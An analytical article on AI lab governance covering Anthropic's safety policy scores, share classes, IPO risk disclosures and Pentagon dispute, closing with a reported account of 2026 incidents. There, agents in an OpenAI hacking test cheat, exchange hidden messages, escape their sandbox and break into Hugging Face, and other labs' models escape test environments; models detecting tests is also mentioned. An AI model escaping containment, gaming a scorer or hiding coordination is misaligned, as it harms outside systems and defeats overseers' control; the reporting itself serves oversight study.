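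They also calculated a "peer ceiling" by taking the best score any company achieved on each criterion. A company that copied the top-scoring practice on every criterion would score 54%.

| Area | What it covers | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | Who decides, who checks and what the company publishes | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | Safeguards, and whether they keep working | 21% | 54% |
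| Risk identification | Finding known and unknown dangers | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | How much risk is acceptable and how to measure it | 17% | 39% |

The gap is widest for governance, which needs no scientific breakthrough. Companies can already appoint a risk officer or an internal auditor, as other industries do. Anthropic scored 75% for describing a senior role of this kind in detail, while the median company scored zero. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for involving internal auditors.

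Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Most used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, which makes it hard to tell whether a company has broken a commitment. Several measured their own risk against that of competitors, and Stelling and colleagues warn that this could let standards fall across the industry. Anthropic's new condition about its lead carries the same risk.

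The scores measure what companies wrote down, which may differ from what they do. SaferAI, which rates AI companies, produced the study, and one of the study's writers also helped develop the method it builds on. A low score partly reflects a demanding benchmark for a young industry. Anthropic's 34% predates version 3.0, which might lose points for the missing pledge and gain some for outside review.

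### Five classes of shares

The trust is harder to change than the safety policy because Anthropic built it into its share structure. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* lists the five share classes in the prospectus.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, among others | One per share, together 49.9% on general matters | Yes |
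| F | Founder LLC, a company whose members are the seven founders | 50.1% on general matters, from a single share | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few special matters | No |

The founders' votes decide who fills the other three board seats. Each founder has one vote in Founder LLC and the majority decides, so any four of them control the whole 50.1%, as Protos points out in *Anthropic IPO Live*. Ben Mann, who is often called a co-founder, isn't a member of the LLC.

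If fewer than three founders remain in Founder LLC for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which the F and E shares disappear. The board would then divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, so a buyer would need more than one annual election to replace most of the board. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* notes that this goes against the trend among large US companies, most of which elect every director each year.

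The trust, which is meant to have five trustees, can't dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, but the four directors it elects can, because they are a majority of the board. The founders helped choose the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, the law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that this might preserve the company's mission or make the trustees less independent, and called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

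thezvi, who went through the prospectus in detail, concludes that the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together. The employees' special votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity. Those employees may care more than most about the mission, but they also work for the founders. When Anthropic first described the trust in 2023, it said that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change it without the trustees' consent, and gave no figure.

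thezvi also thinks the trust looks like a sound governance body rather than one with a particular focus on AI safety. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health. The board has a safety and risk committee, and its members at the time of the filing were Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

### A vote on a delayed model

In an invented example, testers find that a new Claude model is unusually good at hiding what it is doing. The four directors whom the trust elected outvote the other three to delay its release by three months, and the share price falls.

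Angry investors then nominate three new directors who promise faster releases. Every Class A share votes for them, which gives them 49.9% of the vote. Inside Founder LLC, four founders support the existing directors and three support the challengers. The founders' entire 50.1% therefore goes to the existing directors, and the challengers lose.

Suppose instead that four founders side with the investors. The challengers win all three seats but are still a minority on the seven-member board, so the delay stands. To end it, the founders would have to persuade one of the trust's directors or join with employees to overrule the trust.

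The structure therefore protects a delay very well once the board has agreed to it, but does much less to bring one about, because the example assumes that the board voted on the release. As Frazier noted, the prospectus doesn't clearly require such a vote, whereas OpenAI's safety committee has an explicit veto. Under the 2025 version of the safety policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether the safeguards were good enough and informed the board and the trust.

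Counting votes also understates the influence of Amazon and Google. Amazon owns nearly 15% of Anthropic and Google about 13%, according to Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut*, but their shares are non-voting. Sales through their cloud platforms brought in 47% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, according to *Anthropic подаде документи за излизане на борсата* in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, and Anthropic depends on both companies for computing power. Microsoft also had no vote at OpenAI when it helped bring Altman back.

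### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic used about 80 of the 261 main pages of its draft prospectus to warn about risks and 48 to describe its business. SpaceX used about 38 pages for risks in a document of similar length (Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*). Much of Anthropic's risk section covers ordinary matters such as competition, but some of it describes the conflict between safety and sales unusually directly.

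Anthropic told investors that new models drive customers' usage, and therefore its revenue. It called a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases "inherent to remaining at the frontier of AI development". Customers can also leave easily because many of the largest have no long-term contract, according to the Swedish business site Dagens PS' *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*, and two of them brought in nearly a quarter of revenue in 2025. The company depended less on its biggest customers in the first nine months of 2026, when the top five accounted for about a quarter of revenue, according to News' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026).

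Fixed computing contracts add to the pressure. Anthropic has promised to pay $111 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $31 billion to Microsoft, "regardless of actual usage". Its commitments for the year after September 2026 average about $5.8 billion a month, slightly more than its average monthly revenue in the third quarter. If Anthropic delayed a model, it would still earn revenue from its older ones, but it ordered the capacity expecting growth.

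However, NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that Anthropic warned its mission could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities even if that hurt the share price. It has done so at least once, delaying the training of a powerful new model because of security concerns, as The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* reports. The company can evidently still pause without a binding promise, though it now decides when to do so.

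Anthropic also admitted that its tests may not find a problem in time. A model may detect that it is being tested, which the company called "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". Some abilities may appear only after release, and Anthropic might then have to withdraw or retrain a model "at significant expense", as quoted in The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*. If AI speeds up research, new models could arrive too quickly for the company to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

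The company doubts that the insurance industry as a whole could cover a catastrophic AI incident. That is a serious problem for Trout's proposal to make insurance compulsory.

Anthropic's need for new models was visible even before the listing. It released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026, ten days after Amodei had called on the industry to slow down. The company said he was mainly referring to future models that could fully automate AI research. This position is consistent, but it lets Anthropic keep selling better models until it decides that one of them could do that.

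### How much computing power goes to safety

In its prospectus, Anthropic described safety work as "resource-intensive", with uncertain returns, and did not disclose how much it spends on this work. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* adds that safety research competes with model development for computing power, money and skilled staff.

Anthropic had published a partial figure in September, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. In the sample week of 13 to 20 July 2026, about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety. Anthropic counted work that advanced safety and capability equally as capability work. It therefore calls the figure conservative, according to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*.

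One week is a small sample, and a single large training run could change the percentage considerably. The total also covers only research and development, so safety research would presumably be a smaller share of all Anthropic's computing power, which includes the computing used to answer customers' questions.

News reports disagree about what a second figure, 12%, measures. Soni reports that the safety share rose to 12% for research that AI carried out itself. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* instead gives 12% as the share of research computing that went to AI-driven work of any kind.

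The 20% that OpenAI promised its Superalignment team had a different basis, so it can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 6%. But Anthropic at least published a measurement it could repeat, and it plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures.

### The listing

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, above the planned range of $70 to $78. The offering came to $81.3 billion, of which Anthropic received about $79.4 billion before fees, and it raised another $26 billion privately from companies including Nvidia, Google and Microsoft. Reports called it the largest listing ever, although A News points out that SpaceX's reached $86.25 billion once its banks had sold extra shares. Anthropic's banks had 30 days to buy up to 147 million more shares, which would bring the offering to about $93.5 billion.

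About half the institutions that applied got no shares. On 19 November the stock opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, 17% above the offer price, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). By the next day it was trading close to the $83 offer price.

Anthropic was worth $1.3 trillion at the close of its first day of trading, or about $1.76 trillion on a wider measure that appears to include shares that staff and others have a right to receive. By 28 November its value had fallen closer to $1 trillion, according to Nolan. It isn't clear which measure that figure is based on, so the size of the fall is uncertain. Technology shares had been falling since October, so the drop may have had little to do with Anthropic's own prospects.

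Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that on the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that Anthropic's systems are safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he added, some months after the company's dispute with the Pentagon. His promise is close to the pledge that the company dropped in February, and he didn't mention competitors. But a speech has no thresholds or required safeguards, so it would be hard to show that he had broken the promise.

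### Whether shareholders weaken restraint

A listed company has to report its results every quarter, and its share price falls at once if investors are disappointed. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton business school, told CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race towards more autonomous AI while admitting that capability could outpace safety. The private investors are also suppliers, who sell more chips and computing power if Anthropic expands quickly.

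Shareholders usually apply pressure by threatening the directors' jobs, but Anthropic's structure largely prevents that. The company also doesn't need to please shareholders to raise more money soon. It had about $230 billion in cash after the listing and has indicated that it probably won't sell more shares for the foreseeable future, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026).

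The pressure may come from inside instead, as it partly did at OpenAI in 2023. Employees now own shares whose price they can check every day, and some may leave if it falls. The founders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, so they personally gain less from a high share price, but they may still want one so that they can give more away.

Shareholders sometimes want more caution, and Anthropic's founders could ignore them as easily as those who want faster releases. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that activist investors raised children's safety at Meta's annual meetings for years while the company resisted. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about the issue.

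### Securities law as oversight

Listing has made it riskier for Anthropic to mislead people about safety. Under the US Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue over a materially false statement in a prospectus without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Damages depend on how far the shares have fallen below the offer price, excluding any part of the fall that the false statement didn't cause.

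If Anthropic had misdescribed its safety testing, for example, and its share price fell by $20 from $83 when the truth came out, buyers of all 980 million shares could claim up to $19.6 billion, about 13 times the book settlement. That would make L, the part of the harm that the company pays for, much larger than it has been in most AI cases so far. But the money would go to shareholders, and anyone the model had injured would need a separate claim.

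This law punishes false statements but leaves a company free to take risks it has described honestly. Anthropic's long list of warnings therefore informs investors and protects the company, because it will be hard to claim that Anthropic hid the danger of a catastrophe. Version 3.0 of the safety policy has a similar effect, because a company that calls its goals non-binding can miss them without having lied.

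Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, Delaware law also lets shareholders sue its directors for failing to balance profit against the public benefit. In a private company, they need 2% of the shares to sue, which would have cost about $19 billion at Anthropic's May 2026 valuation. In a listed company, $2 million worth is enough, so many more people can now bring such a case. But they may use it to demand either more profit or more caution, and courts give directors a lot of discretion over the balance.

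The Sarbanes-Oxley Act offers a model for stricter checks. Congress passed it in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. It requires the chief executive and finance chief to personally certify the accounts, managers to assess the company's financial controls, and, at large companies, an outside auditor to check that assessment. A newly listed company doesn't need the assessment until its second annual report. The Act also protects employees of listed companies who report securities fraud, which could help someone at Anthropic who knew the company was misleading investors about its tests.

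A safety version would require Amodei to certify that Anthropic had followed its own policy, and an auditor to test whether it had. This would improve on the present system, in which outsiders mostly have to take a lab's word for it. It would also give managers a personal reason to ask whether the tests were finished.

But accountants work to shared standards, while each lab writes its own safety framework. An auditor could check that Anthropic had published a Risk Report on time, but would find it much harder to audit a judgement that the company lacked a significant lead, or a phrase like "may consider". An audit also wouldn't have stopped Anthropic from changing the pledge in February, because the company could then have complied with the new policy.

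### The break with former allies

Many of Anthropic's first employees came from the AI safety movement, and people in the movement had long treated the company as an ally. Some publicly broke with it before the listing. An open letter that week rejected its "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of greater good", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype*. On the day of the listing, more than 100 people protested outside its San Francisco office to demand a ban on AI that improves itself. They included Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned in September.

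Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is "the most likely company to get everyone killed". This is partly a judgement about capability, because if a lab has the best models and plans to use them to build better ones, people who fear that process may consider it the most dangerous lab even if it is also the most careful. Adler now helps run an organisation that sets safety benchmarks for AI companies, so he has a professional interest in outside standards, but he also knows from experience how a lab works.

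Some of the disagreement is among the staff. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher who still works at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity within ten years at more than 10%. Three former employees and two other people familiar with the company told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew to more than 5,000 people. Five unnamed sources can't show what most of the staff think, but people may well join a trillion-dollar company for different reasons than they would join a small research group.

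Other critics doubt the warnings themselves. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations on AI, told the BBC that the researchers' posts had shocked her but that some of the alarm might be "PR and marketing" as the companies approached the stock market. Marketing seems a poor explanation for Coxon's alarm, since he gave up his job, but a better one for alarm from a company that wants investors to see its product as the most powerful technology in history.

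Anthropic replied that it has tried to create a "race to the top", in which it shows that a careful company can succeed and rivals copy its safety practices. Other labs published safety frameworks after Anthropic did, which is some evidence for this. But rivals can also copy a weaker pledge, and if each lab promises to pause only when it is well ahead, none of them has to pause in a close race.

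## The Pentagon contract dispute: a customer against a lab's usage limits

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, met the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, on 24 February 2026, the day the company's weaker safety policy took effect. The meeting was about two limits on how the military could use Claude. No law required either limit, and the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted both removed. The department could stop buying from Anthropic, as any customer could, but it also had much stronger powers over its suppliers.

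### Limits that exist only in the contract

A usage policy is the part of a lab's terms that lists what customers may not do with its model. The ordinary version of Claude also has automatic safeguards that can intervene when someone makes a harmful request. Claude Gov, the version for national security agencies, has only a monitor that records risk scores and can't intervene. Anthropic can't see the scores or the prompts. The limits on military use were therefore purely contractual, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). If the Pentagon had broken them, Anthropic would probably have found out only from a leak.

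The lab's usage policy for the military was already looser than its commercial one, and allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. It always prohibited two uses, which *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) called "mass domestic surveillance" and "fully autonomous weapons".

Amodei objected to mass domestic surveillance partly because of gaps in the law. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He objected to weapons that choose and attack targets without a human mainly because today's AI systems are, he wrote, "simply not reliable enough" to power them. He accepted that such weapons might one day be critical to national defence.

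In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Google, OpenAI and xAI received agreements with the same ceiling that summer.

### From an ultimatum to a blacklist

That autumn, the department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform. It told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and make Claude available to the military and its contractors "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. On 9 January 2026, Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services.

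At the February meeting, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk. Or he might obtain Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. Amodei replied publicly on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede to their request." He also pointed out that Hegseth was treating Anthropic as a danger to national security in one threat and Claude as essential to it in the other.

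Seventy-three minutes before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE all use of Anthropic's technology", but gave agencies such as the defence department six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth wrote that the department must have "full, unrestricted access to Anthropic's models for every LAWFUL purpose". He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

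The formal designation was dated 3 March and reached Anthropic the next day. That morning Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating with Amodei, sent him new contract wording and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Two days earlier, Michael had signed the memo justifying the designation. The memo described Anthropic as hostile and an unacceptable threat to national security.

### What a supply-chain designation does

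A designation lets the department exclude a supplier from certain contracts and keep its products out of other companies' work on those contracts. Amodei said the government had never before applied the designation to an American company.

A hypothetical engineering firm uses Claude to write software for a military radar and for an airline. A designation can force the firm to stop using Claude for the radar, but not for the airline. Hegseth's post would have made the firm drop Claude from both projects. Anthropic stressed this difference to customers on 5 March, when Amodei (2026) wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the letter applied only to the use of Claude as a direct part of the department's contracts.

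The damage still spread beyond defence work. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. One partner switched to a rival model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. A firm may also find it easier to drop Claude altogether than to prove that none of its military work depends on Claude.

The government took four overlapping measures, two of them designations under different laws.

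| Measure | What it did | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order | Told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products | Blocked by a permanent injunction from a California court |
| Hegseth's post | Banned military contractors from any business with Anthropic | Struck down by the same court |
| Designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Excluded Anthropic from national security systems | Struck down by the same court |
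| Designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) | Excludes Anthropic's products from work on the department's contracts | In force; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March, one in California and the other in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., which heard the challenge under FASCSA.

In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and gave her final ruling on 27 August. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, which violated the First Amendment, and had given the company no chance to respond first. The law behind the § 3252 designation concerns sabotage by an "adversary", and she saw no evidence that Anthropic would sabotage its own model. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black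 box" AI model. Lin cancelled the designation (Lee, Ramsden and Baptista, 2026).

In April, the Washington court refused to suspend the FASCSA designation. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September, it upheld the designation two to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that FASCSA covers risks from "any person", so the majority didn't need to find hostile intent. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought FASCSA also required malice.

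Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes two pieces of evidence the majority relied on: Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had claimed that a possible military operation would break its terms. Both look weaker in Lin's account. The agency was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked to fix the problem. The military episode seems to be one in which an unnamed Anthropic executive questioned an operation in a conversation with a software vendor, but Amodei told the department before the designation that the company had no objection.

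The majority also worried that AI is unpredictable. At the May hearing Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Unpredictability is a real concern in a war, but it applies to every lab's models, so it doesn't explain why the department singled out Anthropic.

The courts also disagreed about the motive. The Washington majority thought the government designated Anthropic because it had refused a contract term, and that its public advocacy played no part. The government had made a similar argument to Lin, noting that Amodei had campaigned on AI safety for years without being penalised. Lin's explanation, that the government was punishing Anthropic for its advocacy, fits the evidence better, because the posts attacked Anthropic's rhetoric and ideology, and Michael was still trying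 to sign a contract with the company the government called a threat. But the refusal probably mattered as well.

The ruling could affect other labs. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the government may now be able to use FASCSA against any domestic supplier whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs. In October, Anthropic made a similar argument when it asked the full court to rehear the case (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the full court has reversed rulings that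 favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court doesn't appear to have decided on the request by early December.

In September, the department was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Claude by October, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). Other public bodies have continued to work with Anthropic. On 1 December, the company made its cybersecurity model, Claude Mythos 5.2, available to approved US public-sector security teams through Amazon's government cloud, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026).

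### What OpenAI and Google did

OpenAI announced its own agreement for the department's classified systems within hours of the ultimatum expiring. Its contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons systems, and "high-stakes automated decisions", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

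The first two sound like the limits Anthropic had insisted on. But the contract wording OpenAI published in February allowed "all lawful purposes". It barred the models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy already required human control. The department can change its own policy, so this protection seems weaker than Anthropic's. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei dismissed the agreed safeguards as "safety theater", though he was writing about a competitor that had just signed a deal with his customer.

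Some ChatGPT users deleted the app in protest, and Claude rose to the top of Apple's US download chart. Within days, Altman admitted that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". OpenAI and the department then added a clause against intentional surveillance of Americans, including surveillance that uses personal data bought from companies. The clause addressed the legal gap Amodei had described. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned over the agreement. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case.

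Google had removed its own limits a year earlier, in February 2025. In 2018, after thousands of employees protested against its work analysing drone footage for the Pentagon, it had promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a Google senior vice-president, wrote in a company blog post that there was a global competition for AI leadership, that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together on national security. Google's current promises, of human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, are much less specific.

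Hassabis and Manyika gave a geopolitical reason, but the change also made it easier for Google to sell to the military. Google signed its agreement with the department five months later. That timing is consistent with a commercial motive but doesn't prove one.

### Who should decide on lawful military use

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". After the April ruling, acting attorney general Todd Blanche said military authority belonged to the president and the department, "not a tech company", according to MeriTalk. Neither voters nor Congress can dismiss Amodei, though voters can replace a president and Congress can change the law.

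The government also had a practical argument. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may decline the government's business, but that a supplier of critical technology creates uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful military uses. Michael told the court that, in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the two limits, a call no commander would want to depend on in battle.

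The department also denied wanting to do what Anthropic had prohibited. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had "no interest" in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to WFMD. If so, the limits would hardly have restricted it, and the dispute was mainly about who had the authority to set them.

Amodei replied that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and offered to help it move to another supplier. He also argued that requiring uses to be "lawful" is not enough protection when the law hasn't caught up with what AI can do.

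The government's argument is strong against a supplier that interferes with a system it has already sold, but weaker against one that states its limits in advance when the buyer can go elsewhere. Hegseth had told Anthropic that he had many other vendors, and Lin accepted that the department could choose any vendor. The principle that elected officials should make military decisions justifies ending the contract, but not telling contractors to stop doing any business with Anthropic.

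Anthropic's refusal could keep Claude out of these uses, but they could still go ahead if another lab accepted looser terms. A law passed by Congress would bind every supplier and also answer the objection that nobody elected Amodei. OpenAI says it supports legislation on the highest-risk military uses.

### What the refusal cost Anthropic

Losing the contract itself would cost Anthropic at most $100 million a year, about 2% of its 2025 revenue and 0.3% of its revenue in the twelve months to September 2026. At its revenue rate in the third quarter of 2026, the company takes in the contract's full $200 million in little more than a day.

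The designations and the contractor ban threatened far more. Anthropic told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that the full set of restrictions could cut its defence-related revenue by 50% to 100% and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". The government didn't rebut the estimate, but Anthropic had a reason to describe the worst case because it was asking for a court order. The full restrictions lasted only 27 days before Lin suspended most of them, so the actual loss is probably well below the estimate, though Anthropic's total revenue can't show its size.

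Anthropic is growing so fast that even a serious loss from the dispute would be hard to see in its revenue totals. Its run rate grew by $16 billion between July and the end of October. If the dispute had cost it $2 billion a year in defence business, growth at that pace would have made up for the loss in less than two weeks. The refusal may also have won Anthropic some customers, but the totals don't show that either.

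The government in effect raised the cost to Anthropic of keeping its two limits from a modest contract to potentially billions of dollars. Anthropic could afford to refuse because most of its customers had nothing to do with the military. A smaller lab that depended on defence contractors might have had to give in.

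## The 2026 agent break-ins: deadlines, employee warnings and pauses

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while OpenAI was testing how well they could hack, though nobody at OpenAI had told them to attack Hugging Face. The New York Times later reported that two OpenAI employees had warned executives months earlier that such tests were poorly monitored, and that the executives replied that the models had to come out on time. After the break-in, OpenAI twice paused training and shelved a new model, while competing with Anthropic for customers and investors.

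### How a hacking test reached another company

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code. OpenAI intended them to work alone and without internet access. It left out many of the safeguards it uses for customers because it wanted to measure what the models could do.

Some of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another were among those 198, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Agents looked for ways to cheat, and found a way to exchange messages through a shared internal service and then a way to reach the internet.

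About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR wrote the report with a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety non-profit. It concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they expected it to reject an answer they had obtained by cheating. OpenAI's scorer didn't check for cheating, so the attack didn't improve their scores.

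A research model that OpenAI never planned to release was mainly responsible for the break-ins, although agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems.

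OpenAI had several chances to stop them earlier.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The news did not reach the leaders who handled the July outage |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious activity | On-call staff traced it to agents and decided that the test could continue |
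| 4–8 July | The agents' activity crashed the shared service | OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed testing, without understanding what the messages meant |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face caught and contained the attack |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible | It had also told law enforcement |
| 19–21 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems led staff to the agents | OpenAI began stopping the tests, made the connection to Hugging Face on 20 July and announced it the next day |

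Hugging Face noticed the attack before the company running the test. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* (2026).

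METR's report is the main outside check on OpenAI's account, but OpenAI set the terms. Three researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises. They took no payment, though they used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI decided which dates they could study and could remove confidential material. METR says the report mentions every cut that was important to its conclusions. METR also admits that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators influenced some of its drafting choices, though it stands by its findings.

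The investigation didn't cover OpenAI's own inquiry, its planned fixes or the earlier incidents during training, so it couldn't establish whether managers had rushed.

### Incidents at other labs

Three other labs disclosed similar incidents in the following weeks.

| Company | When it became public | What the company disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Late July, with a fourth case in September | Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests |
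| Meta | Weeks after the Hugging Face attack | A model hacked real systems during testing before release |
| Google | By late September | A model escaped its test environment and attacked outside systems |

OpenAI's agents broke out of a closed environment, whereas Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had accidentally left internet access available, according to Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal article. In The Korea Times' *Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?*, the law professor Angela Huyue Zhang attributes Anthropic's four incidents to miscommunication with the partner and badly configured test environments. Better organisation might have prevented Anthropic's incidents without changing the release schedule.

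OpenAI had the most known incidents. In about a dozen cases, its systems hacked or tried to breach other organisations, including US government websites, according to the New York Times report reprinted by DT Next. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who refused to sign its non-disparagement terms, called this partly "an OpenAI-specific problem" but said other AI companies were not much better.

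### What the employees warned about

The two employees wrote to senior executives months before the break-in. They were worried that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. According to the employees, the executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible to release the models on time, and OpenAI added no security measures. They told the newspaper that colleagues had raised similar concerns for months.

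Drew Pusateri, a spokesman for OpenAI, replied that the company takes safety concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them. He also said OpenAI needed to improve its security faster and had slowed some development.

The New York Times saw messages between the employees and executives, so its report is stronger evidence than an anonymous complaint. But the report doesn't quote the executives' reply or name the models involved. The newspaper is also suing OpenAI over copyright.

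OpenAI's own account supports the employees' main point. Before the incident, the company used automated monitors to read the reasoning of agents in many training runs and in most of its internal coding work, but not in these tests. It later concluded that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI also found that the standard instructions and software around ChatGPT could make a model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the test.

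If the employees' account is accurate, OpenAI decided not to add monitoring partly because of concern about the schedule, and better monitoring would probably have given it a useful warning. OpenAI was already using versions of the safeguards elsewhere.

### Why more time might not have prevented it

A warning helps only if someone acts on it, and staff let the test continue after tracing a 27 June alert to the agents. The monitors that OpenAI assessed in August were also newer than those available when the employees wrote, so the earlier ones might have missed the attack. OpenAI had already tested the sandbox, but the agents escaped by combining flaws that were unknown at the time.

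The release deadline was also only indirectly connected to the model that did most of the damage, since OpenAI never meant to sell it. Delaying another product's launch wouldn't necessarily have changed how staff supervised this model.

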